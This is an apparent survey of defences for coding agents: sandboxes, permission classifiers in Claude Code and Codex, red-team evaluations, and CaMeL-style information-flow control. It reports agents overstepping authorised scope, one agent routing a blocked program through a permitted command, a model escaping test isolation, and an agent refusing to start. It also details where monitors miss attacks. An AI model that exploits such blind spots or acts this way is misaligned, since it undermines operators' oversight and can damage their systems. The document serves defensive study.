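*SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) puts the whole agent in a microVM on a Mac. It treats the agent as the adversary and assumes the agent has full control inside the virtual machine, whether because of an injected instruction or the model's own error. It aims to protect the host's other files and programs, and to stop the agent from leaking data or attacking other systems. A program on the host adds Claude's login credentials to requests, so the credentials stay outside the virtual machine after the first login.

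Prasakis accepts some risks to make SideKernel easier to use. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder. It can also open network ports, which SideKernel automatically makes available on the host, so a hostile agent could offer a malicious service there. A switch blocks all outside traffic except to Claude's API, but operators can't approve individual destinations, and SideKernel doesn't log which ones the agent contacts. A build-repair agent that needs a package registry would therefore have to run with the switch off, which gives it access to the rest of the internet too.

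The argument that SideKernel is secure is based on its architecture, since nobody has formally reviewed the implementation. Prasakis also doesn't measure how much it slows programs down. The evaluation consists of 23 tests for convenience features, such as copying files into the sandbox. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a commercial microVM product, each passed 19, and three other products each passed 12. Because Prasakis wrote both the software and the tests, the scores are better evidence of which features each product has than of which product is best.

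Prasakis also surveyed 80 people, mostly technical professionals, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38%) said they currently ran their agents in an isolated environment. Prasakis expects the true figure to be lower because the sample was unusually aware of security. However, 7 of the 35 people who had never used such an environment gave their agent's built-in sandbox as a reason, so the survey probably misses some people who have partial protection.

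A virtual machine can run an agent's commands without containing the whole agent. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototypes that run every command from the agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox with access only to approved folders and hosts. One uses WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a restricted runtime, and the other two use Apple's container software and the QEMU virtual machine.

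A separate kernel protects the host, but not a token that the operator puts inside the virtual machine or a database that the agent can reach over the network. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models got past their isolation during testing in July 2026 and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How well the controls work in tests

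*HarnessSecurity-Bench*, from October 2026, compares what happens when operators turn these controls on and off. The researchers first looked for ten types of security mechanism in 40 coding agents. Of the 400 pairs of agent and mechanism, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and couldn't tell for the other 112. More than half of the confirmed mechanisms were off by default. The unclear cases made up 53% of the pairs for closed-source products and 16% for open-source ones, so an operator of a closed-source product may have trouble finding out whether a control exists.

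They then ran 2,500 trials on six agents, including Codex CLI and Claude Code, using 23 coding tasks. Each task combined a legitimate user request with misleading material planted in places such as documentation, tool descriptions or packages. Automated checks measured how much of the request the agent completed and whether any of the planned unauthorised effects occurred. The researchers changed one mechanism at a time and repeated each combination ten times.

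The table gives the share of checks that found an attack effect, and the share that found the requested work done.

| Mechanism | Attack effects, off → on | Requested work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
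| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for connected tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each mechanism was tested on its own set of two to four tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the mechanisms. Forbidding particular commands, for example, may look so effective because the attacks in its two tasks used forbidden commands. The filter result comes from one agent, gptme, and the drop in completed work for untrusted projects comes entirely from Gemini CLI, which refused to start.

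The results support two of Codex's local defaults. With the network off, the share of checks that found an attack effect in Codex CLI fell from 100% to zero. Limiting writes to the workspace had the same effect in a separate set of tasks. Going offline cut Codex's completed work from 99.1% to 66.4%, while the write limit did not reduce it. In Claude Code, a similar-sounding limit on file locations made no difference, with attack effects at 97.5% whether it was on or off.

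One task, repairing a project's dependencies, was close to the build-repair agent's job and required access to a package registry. Turning on network isolation in Claude Code reduced attack effects from 100% to zero, but completed work fell from 96% to 76%. The agent could still fix and check the code, but it couldn't install the packages, and the leak depended on that installation. Codex cloud could avoid some of this loss by installing packages during its setup phase, before the agent goes offline. However, the benchmark tested only the local version of Codex, so it provides no evidence on two-phase execution or secret removal.

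Approving every action automatically increased attack effects the most, from 29.2% to 95.6% across the six agents. In the comparison runs, another language model reviewed the requests, so the result doesn't measure how well people review them. In Codex CLI, attack effects reached 81.7% even with that reviewer.

All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2. This made the comparison fair, but the rates may differ with the models that OpenAI and Anthropic supply. The trials also used simulated services. The differences between on and off are therefore more informative than the rates, though they could also change with another model.

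Some controls failed because the agent had another way to do the same thing. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a program that wasn't on its list of permitted commands, and the agent then ran the program through a permitted command. A second trial completed all the requested work without the blocked program. The researchers recommend that vendors test alternative routes to each protected operation and publish, for each version, which controls exist, whether they are on by default and which actions they cover.

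## Who approves a command: people or a classifier in Claude Code

A sandbox can't prevent every harmful action, because an agent often needs access that it could also misuse. The build-repair agent, for example, has to push code, and some pushes do harm. Claude Code originally prompted the user to approve such actions. In auto mode, a permission classifier (a second language model) approves or blocks them instead.

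Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced approval by a classifier in March 2026 as a research preview. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team customers, arguing that it is at least as safe as manual approval because people barely read the prompts. There is fairly good evidence that auto mode is safer than approval by a hurried person, but it's much less clear what share of dangerous actions it lets through. Published estimates of this miss rate range from 5.7% to 81%, mostly because the testers chose different actions.

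### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, which Claude can present for approval before it starts work and which users reject 39% of the time. Users evidently push back when they have something substantial to read, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure inattention.

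Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns the checks off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approve every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

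OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of internal users had approved all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no review at all. In March, Anthropic presented auto mode mainly as an improvement for those users and conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it made the broader claim that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

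### What the classifier reviews

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives the order in which Claude Code decides about an action. With a few exceptions, it works like this:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or operator has written to deny an action, allow it or ask a person. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files in the working directory without review, except for certain protected files such as its own settings.
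3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services.

Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can inspect and undo them through version control, and because reviewing each one would slow down routine coding.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning, mainly to allow harmless actions that the first stage would have blocked.

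Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate scanner checks that output and adds a warning for the agent if the output looks like an attempted hijacking. Anthropic tried giving the classifier everything, but it got worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed fewer of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

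This design often leaves the classifier unable to check facts. If the agent proposes to cancel a job on a shared cluster, the classifier can't check who owns the job because Claude Code has removed the output that shows it.

By default the classifier blocks many actions, including production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage and overwriting a repository's history. A user can override most of these blocks by naming the specific action. Anthropic explains that a user who wants a forced push must ask Claude to force-push the branch, because asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one. No request in the conversation can lift the built-in rule against leaking data.

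Users can also forbid an action in conversation ("don't push"), and the classifier treats that as a reason to block it. But the classifier has to find the instruction in the transcript each time, so the prohibition no longer applies if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any prohibition that must always apply.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the session returns to manual approval.

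That fallback needs a person, which the build-repair agent doesn't have. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run at this point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The operator also has to turn on auto mode, because recent versions start unattended runs in manual mode, which blocks anything that needs approval.

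If the operator chooses the classifier, the default rules should stop the agent from deploying software to production servers. They allow the agent to install packages that the project already declares and to push to the repository's main branch. In March, Anthropic gave pushing directly to the main branch as an example of a blocked action, so an operator who relied on that description would now wrongly expect the push to be blocked.

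The operator should also check how issue reports reach the agent. If the pipeline pastes a report into the agent's prompt, the classifier would presumably treat a stranger's words as the user's request. If the agent instead fetches the report through a tool, the text stays out of the classifier's input.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex has a comparable feature, Auto-review, but approval requests go to the user unless the operator turns it on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer, in which a second Codex agent answers the requests instead of the user and the sandbox stays the same.

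This makes the reviewer's job narrower than that of the Claude Code classifier. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

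The reviewer receives the user's messages and tool output, and it can make its own read-only checks, so it could find out who owns a job. But the tool output can contain hostile text. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of actions caused by prompt injection that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The prompt injection miss rate rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues write that the extra misses were mostly minor cases and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer's decisions. They don't give the number of test cases, so it's hard to judge how precise these rates are.

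### What Anthropic measured in March

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026. It tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The table shows what the classifier's second stage improves and what it makes worse.

| Set of actions | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
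|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted that auto mode would miss more harmful calls so that it would interrupt users far less often. Otherwise, it would wrongly block about one call in twelve, and users would probably go back to turning the checks off.

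Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and it is the most realistic of the miss rates because Claude really attempted those actions. But it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample of dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would be roughly 9% to 30%, so an operator who plans around 17% could see nearly twice as many misses.

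They weren't a random sample either. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to spot too.

The 5.7% figure has a narrower range, about 4% to 7%, because it is based on 1,000 cases. However, Anthropic generated those cases itself, so the range describes how well the classifier would do on similar generated leaks, and real leaks may look different.

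A miss rate also doesn't measure how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. If the classifier misses 17% of them and the agent attempts one in every thousand sessions, a dangerous action will get through in about one session in 6,000. If the agent attempts one in every ten sessions, that rises to about one in 60. Operators can't tell from Anthropic's results which rate of attempts is closer to their own.

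In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic had tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but had found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Auto mode against 1,053 testers

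For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers are calculated from these by subtraction.

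| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone, so a person at this level of attention adds almost nothing to the classifier.

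People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results didn't change with session length. This decline in people's performance is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue that Anthropic has published.

The difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but the setting was artificial. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not hurt anything they cared about. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and this might have made them more careful than usual or more willing to assume that everything on the screen was safe.

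They also lacked knowledge that developers have about their own systems. A developer might know that the build-repair agent's supposed test database holds customers' orders. A hired tester wouldn't know this, and the classifier wouldn't have the information unless somebody had provided it.

The choice of commands probably favoured auto mode. A reviewer can recognise "clearly dangerous" commands from their text, and Anthropic's March analysis found that the classifier was good at recognising danger but weaker at judging consent. So we can't conclude from this study's 11% miss rate that auto mode has improved since the 17% result. The August post gives no new score for the 52 real actions.

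Anthropic changed the classifier in the meantime. It added the unconditional rule against data leaks, rules about which kinds of data may go where, and a check on whether the destination of a push is public or private. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The underlying model has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Sonnet 5 by default in the current documentation. These changes should help, but they also mean each published figure applies to a slightly different product.

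The August post also doesn't update the rate of wrong blocks. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier is useful, but an operator can't judge that without knowing how many of those blocks were correct.

Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that a classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through and asked for more independent confirmation.

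### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how much harm occurred and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

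This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study. But auto mode was still optional at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience, in the kind of work they did and in how close they worked to live systems. Anthropic doesn't report adjusting for these differences.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily, for instance because a blocked attempt looks suspicious, the flagged group would contain many harmless auto mode sessions. The share with real harm would then fall even if auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the total and flagged counts for each kind of session.

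### Tests with deliberate attacks

At Anthropic's request, two outside organisations tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others back. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with both sets.

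The miss rate across both groups fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had already studied. Among attacks it had not studied, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one missed, but let through about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old classifier had also missed 12% of these attacks, the new one would miss nearly 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

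Anthropic warns that the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot, meant partly to develop its testing methods. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the field, since it is building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents (Apollo Research, *AI Agent Monitoring*).

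Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, running each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack in these scenarios would have caused serious harm, such as data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

The 720 runs cover 72 scenarios ten times each, so they are not independent. A model that recognises the trick in a scenario once will probably recognise it in most of the other nine runs. If all 720 runs were independent, seeing no successes would give 95% confidence that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. If each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how alike the repeated runs were. Both limits apply only to attacks resembling these 72. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* discusses a disputed report from August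 2026 that an attack outside that set worked in most of a handful of runs.

Trajectory Labs also ran the same Claude models in `bypassPermissions` mode, which has no classifier. On average, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, which works out to two of 2,160 attempts across the three models. Auto mode therefore had only about two attacks left to stop, so the test provides almost no information about the classifier, though it is good evidence that the models themselves resist these injections.

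The attacks may also have been too easy for these models. Trajectory Labs had refined them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones, though a determined attacker would.

In Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% in full-access mode. Auto-review made a visible difference, but on a model that was easier to hijack. The attacks came through a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built for the test and that lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser tools. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

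### A miss rate of 81%

In spring 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement and reported a miss rate of 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026).

The test used 128 requests for routine maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but its exact scope was not. In one group, the user asks Claude to cancel some old jobs on a shared cluster where other people's jobs have similar names. The other groups involve deleting old code branches, deleting stored files and restarting services. For every request, a fixed rule determined exactly which items Claude was allowed to touch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in simulated environments, and another Claude model judged whether each action had stayed within the rule. A person who rechecked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

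Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Actions | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 | 100% | None |

Part of the difference between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the file edits. The simulated environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored files in ordinary project files. When Claude couldn't find the command it expected, it edited the list directly, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside a project. Most companies keep a cluster's job list on another machine, where this shortcut wouldn't work. But some describe their live infrastructure in project files, and for them the exemption is a real weakness.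 Version control would let someone undo the edit, but perhaps only after an automated system had acted on it.

Leaving out the edits lowers the miss rate only to 70.3%, so most of the difference must have another cause. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To decide correctly, the classifier needed to know which job belonged to whom, but Claude Code withholds from it the tool output that shows this. The test therefore concentrated on cases where the classifier has the least information.

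Somebody had noticed each of Anthropic's 52 actions, whereas Ji and colleagues counted every overstep, including ones a busy developer might never have spotted. Neither set shows what share of dangerous actions auto mode would miss in an average company. Results should be closer to the stress test's for an operator whose agent often works on shared systems with many similar names than for one whose agent mostly edits a single project.

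The 81% figure has a 95% interval of 74% to 87%, which is narrower than its small sample might suggest. Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by grouping all the actions from each request, so that 720 related attempts were not counted as independent. The result still covers only one agent model, four kinds of task and the classifier as it was in April.

The classifier was stricter when the request concerned production systems, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of permitted actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Someone using auto mode for live operations might see many wrong blocks and wrongly conclude that the classifier misses little.

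Auto mode only slightly raised the number of requests Claude completed safely, from 38 of the 128 with all checks off to 42. Most of the gain came from requests to restart services, where the classifier stopped unauthorised restarts in production. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's claim that people do worse than the classifier. People who approve 97% of prompts might well have missed more than 81% of these actions.

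### Showing the approver what a command does

People reading a prompt and classifiers reading a transcript both usually judge a command by its text, which doesn't always show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever the project's build file specifies, which could be removing temporary files or deleting the source code. Willison raised a similar doubt about auto mode. If a project's instructions say to run a helper program from a malicious outside package, he couldn't see how any version of the classifier would detect the problem.

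Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. Caper saves a copy of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, recording what the command does and holding back its output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and any credentials that the command read.
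4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

To test this, Wu and colleagues made 102 tasks in which a harmless-sounding request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A reviewer who judges only by the text can't tell the twins apart.

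Without the report of a command's observed effects, Caper's approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and harm fell to 7.8%. Wu and colleagues also had the model predict a command's effects from the files involved. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the drop in blocked harmless commands came from observing the effects.

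They then installed Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader set of 682 tasks by other researchers. The second result is probably the better guide, because Wu and colleagues built the first set around the weakness that Caper addresses. These figures are not miss rates, because the totals include tasks where the agent avoided harm without any help. Both approvers ran on an OpenAI model, with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the figures for auto mode don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use.

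Caper adds little delay. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added roughly half a second to each approved command.

Caper's main limitation is that it can undo only what happens inside the container. Restoring a saved copy doesn't help once a command has sent data or changed a remote database, so Caper keeps the network off. If the build-repair agent tried to reset the customers' database, Caper would report an attempted connection but couldn't show that the orders would disappear. A hostile program could also detect that it was being observed and delay its attack, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who did this. Caper also covers only shell commands, so the file edits that went unreviewed in Ji and colleagues' test would still go unreviewed.

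### Using a person's attention sparingly

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in its own study let most dangerous commands through. Fewer prompts should help, since the testers did better early on, but they won't be enough, because even then the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. People probably also need more information than a line of code to judge a command. A report like Caper's might provide it, but Wu and colleagues gave their reports only to a model.

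In Claude Code, an operator can require a person's approval for specific commands, such as every push, while auto mode is on. These rules match the command's text, so they can miss a push that the agent writes differently. Where this matters, Anthropic suggests adding a script that inspects the full command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for most work but returns to manual approval when the results will reach other teams. Engineers there also use settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletion.

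Nobody is present to approve commands when the build-repair agent runs. Its operator can withhold the deployment token and also write rules that deny release commands. Claude Code applies these rules before it runs the classifier.

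## Limiting what an agent is authorised to do: CaMeL and revocable permissions

An agent without permission to release software can't carry out a release command, even if a reviewer wrongly approves it. Several research systems fix an agent's permissions before it reads anything hostile, then enforce them with ordinary code. In tests, these systems stop most injected instructions. They are harder to apply to coding agents than to office assistants, because a coding agent has to write files and run programs whose contents depend on text from strangers.

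The alternative, detecting attacks, has a poor record against determined attackers. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) discusses a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adjusting their attempts until something worked. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

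### Which combinations of access are dangerous

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

One GitHub connector had all three. It could read issues anyone had filed, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there. The build-repair agent also has all three, through its issue reports, deployment token and network connection. An operator can block this route to theft by removing any one of them, without having to recognise an attack.

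The trifecta covers only theft, however. An injected instruction to delete a database needs no way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such damage by widening two of the conditions. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

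An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task, for example by browsing the internet first and then permanently losing its connection before it opens internal systems.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and changing state "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters, so an agent without access to sensitive systems can change state only in a place like a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

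Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve an action without checking it. An agent that reads only trusted text can satisfy the rule and still delete a production database by accident.

The coding agent in Meta's example works on production systems, so Meta filters out text by untrusted authors. The build-repair agent can't filter out such text as long as its job is to act on public reports. Its operator can remove the deployment token, but the company's repository is also a sensitive system. The agent therefore still has all three properties, and under Meta's rule someone has to check its changes before they take effect.

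### How CaMeL works

CaMeL lets an agent read untrusted text and use sensitive tools in the same task, but controls how that text can affect what the tools do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

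1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer as a value in the program, and the planning model never sees it.
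4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value inherits the labels of whatever it was derived from, so an address taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small function that considers the call, its arguments and their labels. The policy might allow the reminder only if the address is already known, and otherwise ask the user.

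Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, even with this split, hidden instructions in the email could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The agent would then follow its original plan but send the message to the wrong person.

The labels and policies are meant to close this gap. They are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. CaMeL calls its labels "capabilities", but in older security research a capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder the right to do something.

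### What CaMeL guarantees

If the user's request is trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly, untrusted text can't add a step to the plan or call a tool by itself. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value the model returns. That value can reach a tool only in a call the policy allows.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses the design in a small formal language and provides a theorem about which inputs can affect which outputs. In its email example, an injected prompt can't change the outgoing message's subject or body, because the planner wrote both before anything read the email. But the recipient's address comes from the email, so a policy has to protect it.

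CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a value is true, that the planner understood the request, or that the operator wrote a sensible policy. For example, if a user asks the agent to pass on a meeting time from an email and the policy checks only the recipient, the agent can send a false time to the right person. CaMeL stops an honest mistake, such as resetting the wrong database, only if a policy happens to forbid the call.

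Two teams have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, compared the share of tasks an agent completed with and without CaMeL in the absence of attacks. Adding CaMeL lowered completion from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

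*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a much larger loss in task completion. An adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%), against 59 for SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed the user's task in only 31% of those runs. Differences in the models and in how each team connected CaMeL to the benchmark probably explain much of the gap between the two sets of results, so an operator should measure the loss on their own tasks.

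The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues found that a standard AgentDojo attack failed even against their undefended agent. The better reason to use CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which also matters for attacks that aren't in any benchmark.

Later work has found limits and extended the design:

- CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs, so it can enforce a rule such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a plan breaks a rule, the planner gets an example of how and can try again. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans.
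- *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a failure when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent correctly treats text from a database as untrusted, but the text then reaches another agent's planner as part of its instructions.
- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times over an undefended agent, rising to 6.57 times with an extra check on what the screen shows. Some manipulated screen content got past even that check.

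### The build-repair agent under CaMeL

CaMeL would work well for some of the build-repair agent's tasks. Suppose the operator asks it to update a package called `parser` to whichever version report 512 recommends. The planner could write this:

```
report = read_issue(512)
version = ask_quarantined_model("Which version is recommended?", report)
set_dependency("parser", version)
```

Instructions hidden in the report can't make this program look for a token or contact another server, but they can make the quarantined model return the number of a compromised version. A policy that accepts only versions the company has approved would block that version.

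The agent usually has to repair whatever fault a report describes, which is much harder to plan in advance. The planner hasn't seen the report, the source code or the failing test, so it can't specify which file to change. It could write a general program that has the quarantined model read everything and propose a patch, then applies the patch, runs the tests and repeats a few times. But then the quarantined model makes nearly all the important decisions while reading an attacker's text. Every patch it proposes carries an untrusted label. If the policy rejects such patches, the agent can't repair anything, and if it accepts them, an attacker can use injected text to sabotage the source code.

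One AgentDojo task has a simpler version of the same problem. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a standing rent payment to match. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL refused the correct payment, presumably because the new amount came from a file where an attacker could have planted text.

Running the tests is also a problem, because CaMeL's interpreter treats `run_tests()` as a single call. It uses labels to track values through the planner's program, but not data inside the separate programs that the tests start. Those programs can read any file and use any connection that their sandbox allows. Bouras and colleagues point out that CaMeL's own evaluation covered web and email agents rather than coding agents.

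An operator could still use CaMeL for the steps around the repair, to control who gets notified, which repository the agent works on and where the pull request goes. Another agent would write and test the patch in a sandbox without secrets, and a person would then review the patch as untrusted code.

### Separate permissions for each part of a repair

Bouras and colleagues designed their system, CapScope, for this kind of work. Before the agent reads the repository, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes the permissions the repair will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it as an upper limit.

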